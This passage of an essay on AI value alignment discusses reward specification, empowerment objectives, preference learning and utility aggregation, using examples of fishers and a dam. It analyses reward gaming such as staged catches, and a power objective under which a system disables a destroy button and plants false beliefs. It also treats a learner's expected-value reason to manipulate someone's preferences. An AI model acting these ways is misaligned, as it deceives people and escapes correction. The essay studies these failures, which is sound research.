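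Grietzer also claims that the interests of people who reason like this are nearly impossible to translate into a utility function for an optimising AI system. That seems too strong as a claim about encoding, because a ranking of whole histories can take into account how people act. It is more plausible as a warning about optimisation, because a system that maximises the amount of honesty in the world will tell one lie to prevent ten, whereas someone who promotes honesty honestly will not. Designers could rank every history in which the system tells a lie below every history in which it tells none. But this turns honesty into a rule, and Grietzer thinks rules are brittle too.

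Grietzer suggests that AI systems could take up "support practices". A good couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without becoming a party to it. A ghillie likewise rows an angler's boat and knows where the salmon lie but leaves the casting to the angler. Grietzer admits that a system in this role might still harm outsiders to help the people it supports.

### Trying to score the fishing

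Suppose an engineer wants to encode one fisher's interest. The table shows what happens on a typical day if the fisher fishes alone, if the system delivers fish to her, and if it secretly drives fish into her net.

| What happens | Fish at home | Fish she lands herself | Fish she would land if she cast badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fishes alone | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| The system delivers fish | 30 | 0 | 0 |
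| The system drives fish into her net | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A reward for fish in her home ranks her own fishing last, because it scores a fish the same whoever caught it. The obvious fix is to add who caught each fish to the state, the description of the situation that the reward function uses, and to count only the fish she lands herself. Deliveries then score nothing, but the system can score highest by staging an easy catch for her.

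As the last column shows, the problem with the staged catch is that it stays the same however she casts. If an engineer subtracted that column from the one before it, the scores would be 15, 0 and 0, and her own fishing would rank first. But the system could raise this score by making fishing harder. If it muddied the water so that she caught 18 fish on a good day and none on a bad one, the score would rise from 15 to 18, even though she would catch fewer fish.

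The engineer therefore has to know which difficulties are part of fishing and which are just obstacles. Fishers accept boats, nets and weather forecasts, may disagree about sonar, and would reject fishing in a barrel. An objective can include these standards, but they have to come from people who know the practice.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Another problem arises when the point of an activity is a pattern of actions. The usual reward functions in machine learning, called Markov rewards, score each step separately. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

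Their smallest case has two states and two actions. Suppose that a fisher goes out every morning and every evening and chooses between the upper bank (a) and the lower bank (b). By custom, everyone uses each bank once a day so that neither gets overfished. "a then b" and "b then a" are both fine, while "a then a" and "b then b" break the custom. The score for a day is the sum of the two rewards:

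V(ab) = R(morning, a) + R(evening, b)

V(ba) = R(morning, b) + R(evening, a)

Adding these two lines gives the same four rewards as adding the scores for staying on one bank, so

V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb)

Suppose ab and ba both get the highest possible score, M. Then V(aa) and V(bb) add up to 2M. Neither can be more than M, so both must equal M. Any Markov reward that makes the two customary plans optimal therefore also makes the two forbidden ones optimal. Discounting the evening's reward doesn't change this, because the discount affects V(aa) + V(bb) and V(ab) + V(ba) equally.

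The engineer could make one plan the best by rewarding *a* in the morning and *b* in the evening, but that would remove the fisher's freedom to start on either bank. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when one can list the acceptable actions for each state separately and accept every combination. The custom fails this test because the right bank in the evening depends on which bank the fisher chose in the morning. Similarly, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if a random mixture is optimal, each action in it is optimal too.

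Such cases are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, so these shares are weak evidence of how often human customs cause this problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

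Adding history to the state solves the fisher's case. The evening becomes two states, "evening after a" and "evening after b", and the reward is 1 for switching banks (ab or ba) and 0 for staying (aa or bb). Storing the full history soon becomes impractical, since thirty choices between two banks have more than a billion possible histories. Here the system needs to store only the morning's choice, but the engineer must know the custom to see that this is enough.

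Another solution is to keep a separate score for each bank and require at least one visit to each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward characterises it. The impossibility result therefore limits only a common format for rewards. Preferences over whole histories can still rank ab and ba above aa and bb.

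### Empowerment

Instead of scoring the fishing, an objective could protect the fishers' ability to fish and leave the rest to them. The usual measure, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is called empowerment. It is the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states, or the most information that her choice of action could carry about what happens afterwards:

E = max Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

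Here p(a) is how often she takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability that this action leads to state s, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The sum covers all actions and states, and the maximum is over all the ways she could divide her choices among the actions.

Suppose three paths each lead a fisher reliably to a different pool. If she uses the paths equally often, p(s|a) is 1 for the pool at the end of the path and p(s) is 1/3 for every pool. Each logarithm is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. No other division of her choices gives a higher average, so this is her empowerment. A fourth path to one of the same pools would add nothing, and a flood that left only one pool within reach would reduce her empowerment to 0.

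Empowerment also detects the staged catch, because if the same 30 fish end up in her net whatever she does, her actions carry no information about the catch. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that measures of which states remain reachable can miss this loss, because someone else may be bringing those states about.

### Assistants that try to empower people

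An empowering assistant can choose whatever gives a person's actions more influence over the future, without inferring what she wants. In an early version, Du and colleagues (2020) estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states varied. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) say in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that this method produced excellent results in some settings but was hard to scale up. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure, the number of choices open to the other agent. Yang and colleagues describe this measure as depending on that agent's states and not on its actions.

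Myers and colleagues measure "effective empowerment", the information a person's actions carry when she behaves as she currently does. Their assistant learns to estimate it from experience and acts to keep it high now and later. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks, including grids with obstacles, and could also help in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also prove that maximising effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that her possible aims are spread evenly over all states, which is false for someone who cares mainly about one activity, such as fishing.

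Effective empowerment gives an odd result if the fisher can reach all three pools but goes to her favourite on 98 per cent of days and to each of the others on 1 per cent. Her choices carry only about 0.16 bits, although her empowerment in the original sense is still 1.58 bits. Her devotion to one pool therefore counts, on this measure, as almost the same as having no choice.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The training method picks the longest continuation of a person's text to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and the assistant learns to write that part. This leaves the person free to concentrate on design decisions. The division of labour is sensible for boilerplate code, but predictability doesn't show whether someone wants to do a task herself, since a fisher may mend her nets the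 same way every evening and love doing it.

### A human-power objective

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They think a measure of power should count the goals a person can attain, not just the information in her actions. A goal is a set of world states in which she has what she wants. The system doesn't try to learn which goals she actually has. It needs only a model of how she would behave if she had each of them. Her individual power is

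I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is roughly the probability that she attains goal g when she pursues it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable goals, and they suggest a value of 2. If she can attain any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k, so three sure pools again give 1.58 bits.

Empowerment and power differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one path leads to pool 1 or 2 with equal probability, and another leads to pool 3 or 4 in the same way. Her empowerment is 1 bit, because her choice determines which pair she ends up in. But she can reach any particular pool only half the time, so with ζ = 2 her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0. Power seems the better measure for someone who wants to fish a particular pool.

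Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from the objective. Because people make more mistakes when they have more options, the system would offer a person about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. For ζ = 2 and β = 2, that is about six. In one model, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. Asking her to confirm once raises her ability to get what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The system would also usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might give people false beliefs about each other if true ones would make their goals harder to attain.

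These results come from simplified models without experiments. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a small grid, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a green square. The robot did not know that she wanted to reach the square, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. So the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a model of the person's actual goal. But almost any goal on the far side of the door called for the same help, so the test could not show what happens when goals conflict.

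### Options and worthwhile activity

A fisher can gain options and still lose what she cares about. Suppose she can reliably attain four goals, including a day's fishing, so her power is 2 bits. The system then closes the river and offers her five new kinds of home delivery. She can now attain eight goals, and her power rises to 3 bits because the objective gives every goal the same weight.

Defining goals as world states also brings back the problem of authorship. If the goal is "fish on the table", a robot that brings fish whenever she asks makes the goal more attainable than fishing does. The engineer can add "she caught them herself" to the description of the state, but the system can still trade this off against its other goals.

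Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would protect the fishing if the system learned that she cares about it. But the objective would then depend on inferring her goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Practices also require people to give up options. An apprentice who spends ten years learning to build boats has fewer careers open to her at the end than at the start. MacIntyre would say she has gained goods she could not have had otherwise. A measure that counts attainable goals can count this gain only if its list includes building a good boat, and it still won't show why that goal was worth giving up the others.

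### Power for one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers one person may also take power from someone else. Yang and colleagues built grid environments in which an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander is present. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

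On the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues designed the grids to bring out this problem, and the bystander never adapts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would happen in an office or on a river. The results do show that an assistant can cause the problem without aiming to harm the bystander.

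Heitzig and Potham try to prevent such losses by combining everyone's power in a way that favours those with little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers all the people affected, and a smaller sum means more total power. A larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but gains to two other people can. If three fishers have 1 bit each, the sum is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum is 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, so the system would prefer to take away that fisher's last choice.

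A designer can rule this out with a larger ξ. Protecting one fisher's last choice against any gains to a thousand others requires a ξ of about 10. But at that value, raising one fisher's power from 1 bit to 1.01 bits would justify cutting the power of a thousand others from 10 bits to 3, leaving each with 8 sure options instead of 1,024.

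## Whether a learner can find these interests in human choices

An engineer can write a known need into an objective. Value learning should help when nobody has written the interest down and a program has to infer it from what people do. An observer can see that the woman at the pond usually drinks there instead of using the free tap. Working out what she wants, or what would be good for her, takes a further step. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that no amount of observation can justify that step on its own.

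### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R scores her actions, and the planner p turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and irrationality, including her habits, biases and false beliefs. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

A learner sees π and has to work out both p and R, which is similar to finding two numbers from only the fact that their product is 12.

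Suppose that the woman goes to the pond one morning. At least three explanations fit.

| Her planner | Reward for the pond | Reward for the tap | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Make the pond easier to reach |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Steer her to the tap |
| Goes to the pond whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

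The same method works for everything she does in her life. If a reward function assigns 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward will reproduce all her behaviour. Negating both the planner and the reward gives the same behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel. A third planner ignores rewards and just does what she does, so it fits any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

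In this case, the second explanation supports recommending the tap, which would do her good. But this is luck, because the same explanation implies that whenever she catches the bus home, she wanted to miss it.

Learners that use the Boltzmann rule avoid the problem only because their designers rule out negative values of β before the learners see any data. With β = 1, her record of choosing the pond on 19 days in 20 implies that the pond is better for her by about 2.9 units. The record fits equally well with β = −1, which implies that the tap is better by the same amount.

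More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. For example, the arbitrary unit of utility does no harm, and if two rewards lead a rational person to act the same way in one setting, a learner can often tell them apart by watching her in others.

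The choices of sane people can be ambiguous in the same way. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand that loses only if Bob has the right two cards, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob probably lacks those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites for this hand, but calling is sensible under either one, given the belief that goes with it. Seeing how Alice reached her decision would help only if the observer already knew which of her mental processes estimated the cards and which read Bob's manner.

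### Why simplicity does not help

When rival hypotheses fit the same data, as often happens, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The hypothesis that a woman is trying to get the worst of everything sounds contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward yields the woman's policy, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. Suppose the shortest program for her policy takes a million bits, and converting in either direction adds at most a hundred. Then no explanation that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and each of the three takes at most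 1,000,100, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

Changing two minus signs also adds almost no complexity to an explanation. So even if the learner found the right explanation, simplicity would not distinguish it from one with the opposite reward.

The right explanation is probably longer than the three bad ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of behaviour includes those prices, but not how much of each price came from liking the chocolate and how much from the number. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right explanation is longer, but they label this a conjecture and do not prove it. The part they do prove depends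 on the programming language used to write the explanations. Somebody could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character, though it would be hard to justify that language without already knowing the answer.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes a comparison with physics that helps show why this matters. If two theories make identical predictions, no observation will change their relative probability, but physicists can use either one and get the same results. Two accounts of the woman's preferences may also make identical predictions, but a system will send her to the pond if it acts on one and to the tap if it acts on the other.

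People guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that nobody could learn from behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind would let a learner infer the rest.

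This removes one advantage that preferences might seem to have over needs, though it does not refute preferentism. Both views need starting assumptions that a learner cannot get from the data. A needs theorist has to build in the assumption that illness is bad for people, while a preferentist has to build in the assumption that people mostly choose what they prefer, and specify which of their choices to treat as errors.

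### Whether there is a utility function to find

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the woman has a true reward that the learner cannot identify. Charlie Steiner, in *Humans aren't agents*, doubts that people have one. He begins with a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature. In an ordinary house, we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it wants the house at 20 degrees. If somebody blocks the vents to the upstairs rooms, the thermostat does nothing about it and behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these it really wanted, because the wanting is part of a convenient model of the thermostat, not part of the thermostat itself.

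Steiner thinks that the best model of what a person wants depends on circumstances too. In his distant ancestors' environment, he would have acted as if he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available, he eats those, so "he wants tasty food" becomes the better model. Predicting what he would do after an injection of heroin would require a model of chemistry instead of taste. Each model works in some circumstances, but Steiner denies that any of them is the level at which his true values can be found.

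If Steiner is right, a learner watching a fisher on an open river has a problem that better inference cannot solve. "She wants fish" and "she wants to fish" predict the same behavior until someone starts delivering fish to her. Even then, her response may not reveal which she wanted all along, because there may have been no fact about that before the deliveries began.

Readers of the post raised two good objections. Some argued that people can introspect and thermostats cannot, so the comparison ignores the best evidence about what people want. Steiner largely agrees, but thinks introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function over states of the world. Others argued that anyone who builds an AI system wants something from it, and so cannot consistently deny that people want things. Steiner accepts that people want things in the everyday sense, and denies only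 that there is a single privileged way to infer a person's wants from her physical state.

On this view, a value learner could still learn to describe people's beliefs and desires in a way that guides its plans well, and it might learn to do this from how people describe each other. Those descriptions would be one source for the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs, but an unreliable one. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people reported different values depending on the order of the questions. A related post, *The AI is the model*, adds that the terms an AI system uses to predict the world do not include a state such as wanting to go to the gym. The system at the dam, for example, may predict the river perfectly in litres per second and still have to learn what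 counts as fishing.

If people have no fixed utility function, this would make the most trouble for the view that a machine should discover which life each person prefers. It would matter much less for views based on needs, because pond water makes the woman ill however one models her desires.

### What the Deep Value Benchmark measures

Language models learn many assumptions about people from human text and bring them to any new evidence. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which interpretations of people's choices those assumptions favor. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she values making her own decisions or that she likes family doctors. The two conclusions would lead it to recommend different doctors.

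The benchmark deliberately creates many such coincidences. It uses eleven deep values, such as justice, avoiding harm and tradition, and twenty surface preferences, such as formal or informal address. A model first reads up to 40 choices by an invented user, who might always pick an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is just and speaks informally. The model then predicts the user's choice when the speaking styles are swapped, so that the agent that avoids harm speaks informally and the just one speaks formally. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value.

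Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models: two versions of Gemini 2.0, five models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, and two sizes of Llama 3. Over roughly 105,000 predictions, the models followed the value 30 per cent of the time. Individual models ranged from 23 to 40 per cent, so all of them followed the surface preference more often than the value. Larger models did slightly worse overall. Results differed more by value than by model size, and the models followed tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism 42 per cent.

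The examples do not favour the value over the surface preference, which makes the 30 per cent figure less damning than it seems. Suppose a learner initially considers the two explanations equally likely, and each gives the observed choice a 95 per cent chance. Every example multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, so they are still even after 40 examples. An ideal reasoner's score would therefore not change with the number of examples, and the models' scores hardly did. The score measures what a model assumes about people, not how well it learns from them. It is also unclear whether that assumption is wrong, since many choices have shallow reasons and there is no fact about what an invented user cared about.

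In a more worrying follow-up experiment, the researchers told the models to go by the deeper value, and the rate rose only to 33 per cent. That instruction removed the ambiguity about what the models should do, so a rate below half looks like a real failure. The same models did well when told which values the options expressed, which suggests they had trouble working out which value lay behind a series of choices. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 per cent, apparently because they focused on the surface features in their reasoning.

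It is unclear whether people would do better. Human participants predicted a user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so they did not have to infer it from examples. The models saw the examples only in a prompt, and training on such data might have a different effect. Developers have since replaced all nine models with much stronger ones, so the models' results are weak evidence about current systems.

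### Methods that do recover values

Other researchers infer values from preference data by specifying in advance which values to look for. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. The researchers assumed that the choices reflected three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. They also assumed that everyone understands these values in the same way and that each person ranks routes by a weighted sum of them. The algorithm then had to sort the travellers into groups and find each group's weights.

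With three groups, the method matched about 85 per cent of each traveller's choices on average. Around 262 travellers put nearly all the weight on comfort, 88 put most of it on time and 38 put most of it on cost. The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, yet business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. This is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences between people.

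The result is weaker evidence that the method found the travellers' values. No traveller said which route was more comfortable. The researchers supplied those comparisons themselves, defining a more comfortable route as one with fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where a route was better on one count and worse on the other, they left the comparison to be learned by the model. When a single set of weights had to fit everyone, almost all the weight went to comfort. The researchers suspect that this freedom allowed the model to fit choices it could not otherwise explain, so "comfort" may partly stand for whatever the rest of the model left unexplained.

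The researchers also trained an ordinary reward model on the same choices, without giving it any information about values. It matched about 96 per cent of them, far more than the method with values. But the parts of the network that should have represented time, cost and comfort agreed with the researchers' definitions about half the time or less. The model that predicted the choices best had therefore not recovered the values, which is broadly what Armstrong and Mindermann's work would suggest.

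In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the method to behaviour over time. They tested it on simulated agents whose true rewards they knew, having written them. Some were firefighters who cared to different degrees about professional procedure and about saving lives no matter what. Others were drivers who weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. Each agent compared pairs of episodes overall and on each value separately. On comparisons the learner had not seen, the new method predicted about 97 per cent of the firefighters' overall preferences and 91 per cent of the drivers'.

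The older method still predicted almost 92 per cent of the firefighters' preferences, but a policy trained on its learned rewards was useless. An objective can evidently agree with people on most comparisons and still be bad to maximise. The new method avoids this problem by asking the agents about behaviour the system itself is likely to produce.

Both studies show that a learner can recover values when it has the right list and the assumptions hold. In the simulations, the assumptions held because the researchers designed the agents to satisfy them. A weighted sum cannot represent the values of the fisher's daughter, who ranks neither career above the other, or of a town that gives safe water absolute priority. If the list for the dam contained only income, yield and reliability, the method would still return weights, but none for the infants. Asking which route is more comfortable also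 differs from asking which one people prefer. The learner recovers comfort as a value partly because somebody gave it evidence about comfort.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) assumes less about the content of values and more about people's ability to talk about them. In the main study, 21 participants taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simulated agent that gathers apples near other agents' orchards. Nine others decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The system, built on GPT-3.5, showed a participant a varied set of examples and asked for comments. It then guessed which features she was relying on, suggested others and let her respond. Next it asked about the case it was least sure of. A language model then used the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf.

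This method was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. It doesn't need a list of features or weights, so a participant can bring up ownership or intention if those matter to her. But it assumes that she has latent values that reflection can turn into definite preferences, and that a language model understands her words roughly as she does, so it can't be used with infants.

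### Preferences that the question helps to make

Blair and colleagues designed the dialogue around the psychological finding that people facing an unfamiliar choice often construct a preference on the spot instead of recalling one they already have. If so, whoever asks the question helps shape the answer. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, the price people named depended partly on a number the experimenters had brought to their attention.

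Suppose researchers ask fishers whether they would give up the river in exchange for deliveries. If the researchers first ask how many fish the fishers need, 70 per cent say yes. If they first ask about the fishers' mornings on the water, 30 per cent do. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a learner would infer from the first version that deliveries are better by about 0.85 units, and from the second that they are worse by the same amount. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two versions gives a difference of zero, which would suggest that the fishers are indifferent, though perhaps none of them is. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise, but it would still depend on which question came first.

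A defender of preferences can reply that some ways of asking are better than others, and that a learner should trust the answers people give after careful thought. Blair and colleagues make this argument. It works if careful thought reveals something that was already there, because different good methods should then lead to similar answers. If people instead form their views during the conversation, two equally careful interviews could leave the same fisher with different preferences, and there would be nothing for the learner to be right about beforehand. *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought* distinguishes whether there is a fact about people's values from whether they revise their views as if they were closing in on one, as they may do.

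The study of respectful behaviour does not distinguish between these possibilities, because participants labelled the 50 test cases after talking to the system. The dialogue may have uncovered what they already thought respect involved, or it may have suggested features that they then used in labelling. Either way, a model given the dialogue would predict their labels better than one without it.

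The problem is worse when the system can influence people as well as ask them questions. A company may show people manipulative advertisements and then take their purchases as proof that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show how a learner could have a reason to do this deliberately. Suppose a system is 98 per cent sure that a fisher cares about fishing, and left alone she would score 10 on that measure. The system could instead persuade her to pursue something very easy to get. She would then score 100 if the new pursuit were what she truly wanted, which the system gives a 2 per cent chance, and 9 if she truly wanted to fish. Persuading her therefore has an expected score of 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 9 = 10.82. This is higher than the 10 she would score if left alone, even though the system is almost certain that it would be talking her out of what she cares about.

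Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the system that asks the questions separate from the one that benefits from the answers. They can also exclude choices made under the system's influence, but that requires a rule about which influences are legitimate. A leaflet about the pond and a misleading advertisement both change what people choose, and the difference between them does not show up in the choices.

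### Tests in which choices and interests come apart

Most of these studies score a learner by how well it predicts choices or stated preferences. That is the wrong measure here, as the example of the woman at the pond shows. A better test would score the learner on how well it identifies the interest, using cases where researchers know the interest independently of the choices and know that the choices depart from it.

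The easiest way to start is to simulate pairs of towns whose residents make identical choices, although one town's pond is dirty and the other's is clean. A learner that sees only the choices must give the same answer about both towns, so it can be right about at most half of them. Researchers could then add one kind of evidence at a time, such as clinic records or the choices of a few residents who have read a report on the water. A harder version would include residents who read the report but keep drinking from the pond because they no longer mind the pain it causes.

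Tests with real people could address weaknesses in the existing studies. A new version of the Deep Value Benchmark could replace invented users with people who record their reasons before the learner sees their choices. The reflective dialogue study needs a group who label the cases before talking to the system, and participants randomly assigned to one of two different dialogues. If both dialogues led people to the same judgements, it would be more plausible that they had latent values to find.

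Interests in acting are the hardest to test, because the views differ on the right answer once a fisher has stopped missing the river. Researchers would do better to start with cases where the views agree, such as a fisher who takes the deliveries because the river is closed and says before and afterwards that they are no substitute. Her choices look the same as those of a neighbour who is glad to be rid of the early mornings.

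How a learner passes such tests would matter as much as whether it passes. If it could identify the dirty pond from choices and one general assumption, such as that people choose better when they know more, preferentists could fairly claim that preferences were enough evidence. But if it succeeded only after an engineer had put "illness" on its list of things to look for, the engineer would have identified the need, and the learner would only have estimated its size.

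## How equal weighting and equal satisfaction treat unlike interests

Even if a learner passed every such test, and the AI system at the dam knew exactly what the farmer, the fishers and the infants had at stake, the system would still have to choose one schedule for all of them. Treating them equally can mean several things, which can lead to different schedules.

### Ten litres of water

A tanker has ten litres of clean water left. The infants in one house need all ten to drink, and a farmer would like five to rinse his windscreen. For simplicity, assume that each litre benefits its recipient as much as the one before.

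*A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* quotes Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, whose principle of equal consideration of interests gives "equal weight in our moral deliberations to the like interests of all those affected". Only like interests get equal weight, so one infant's thirst counts as much as the same thirst in another infant or a calf. But quenching thirst and cleaning a windscreen are not like interests, so the principle does not require balancing them evenly, and the infants get all ten litres.

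Giving each claimant equal weight produces a different result. Fully satisfying any claimant then has the same value, say 1, so a litre is worth 1/5 to the farmer and 1/10 to the infants. The total is highest if the farmer gets his five litres and the infants get the other five, which adds up to 1.5, compared with 1 if the infants get everything. The farmer comes first because it takes fewer litres to satisfy him.

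Equal satisfaction gives each party the same fraction of the amount requested for it. The requests total 15 litres, so each party gets two thirds of its amount, or 6.7 litres for the infants and 3.3 for the windscreen.

Equal consideration gives the most sensible answer here, but only because somebody has judged that thirst is more serious than dirt. The other two rules don't require that judgement, which makes them attractive when people disagree about how serious an interest is.

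### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to say how to combine people's preferences. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it for a finite set of outcomes. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries over these outcomes by expected utility, and that a social observer, who ranks them on everyone's behalf, does the same. It also assumes a Pareto principle. If everyone ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q, so does the observer, and if somebody also strictly prefers p, the observer strictly prefers it too. It follows that

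v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

Here v₀ is the observer's utility function, v₁ to vₙ are the individuals' utility functions, c is a constant and the weights w are positive. The weights are also unique if, for each individual, there is some pair of lotteries where she prefers one to the other and every other individual is indifferent.

If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer must be too, so social utility can depend only on individual utilities. If a coin, fair or biased, decides between lotteries p and q, each person's utility for the toss is the average of her utilities for p and q, weighted by their chances. The same holds for the observer. The formula that turns individual utilities into social utility must therefore preserve these weighted averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

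The theorem does not determine the weights. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody fixes the units. For example, an engineer can multiply the farmer's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten without changing any decision.

Amartya Sen raised another objection, which Weymark later formalised. The theorem's assumptions concern only how people rank lotteries, and the square roots of the farmer's utilities would rank the lotteries in the same order. If those square roots are the measure of his well-being, the theorem's sum is not a sum of well-being.

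A preference for equality and absolute priority for one interest also conflict with the theorem's assumptions. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, points out that a sum does not depend on how utility is distributed, which many analysts regard as a fatal flaw, and that anyone who wants to add a preference for equality must give up either the observer's rationality or the Pareto principle. As for absolute priority, a town that puts safe water before everything else would reject any chance of a better harvest that carried the slightest risk to the water. Expected utility theory excludes such preferences.

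### Putting the farmer and the fishers on one scale

Suppose the farmer gives irrigation (A) a score of 100, even release (B) 60 and the spring flood (C) 0. The fishers give the same schedules 0, 5 and 10. Adding the scores favours A only because the farmer used bigger numbers. If he had scored the schedules from 0 to 10, the totals would have been 10, 11 and 10, and B would have won.

Normalisation tries to prevent this by rescaling everyone's scores before adding or comparing them. Range normalisation sets each party's worst option at 0 and its best at 1:

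(u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave that name to the rule of adding up these scores and derived it from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for voting. Variance normalisation instead divides each party's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Subtracting the average as well doesn't change which option is chosen. Another family of rules uses range-normalised scores but selects the option whose lowest score is highest.

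| | A: irrigation | B: even release | C: spring flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's scores | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Fishers' scores | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Raw sum | 100 | 65 | 10 |
| Farmer, range-normalised | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fishers, range-normalised | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Range-normalised sum | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Variance-normalised sum | −0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Lowest range-normalised score | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

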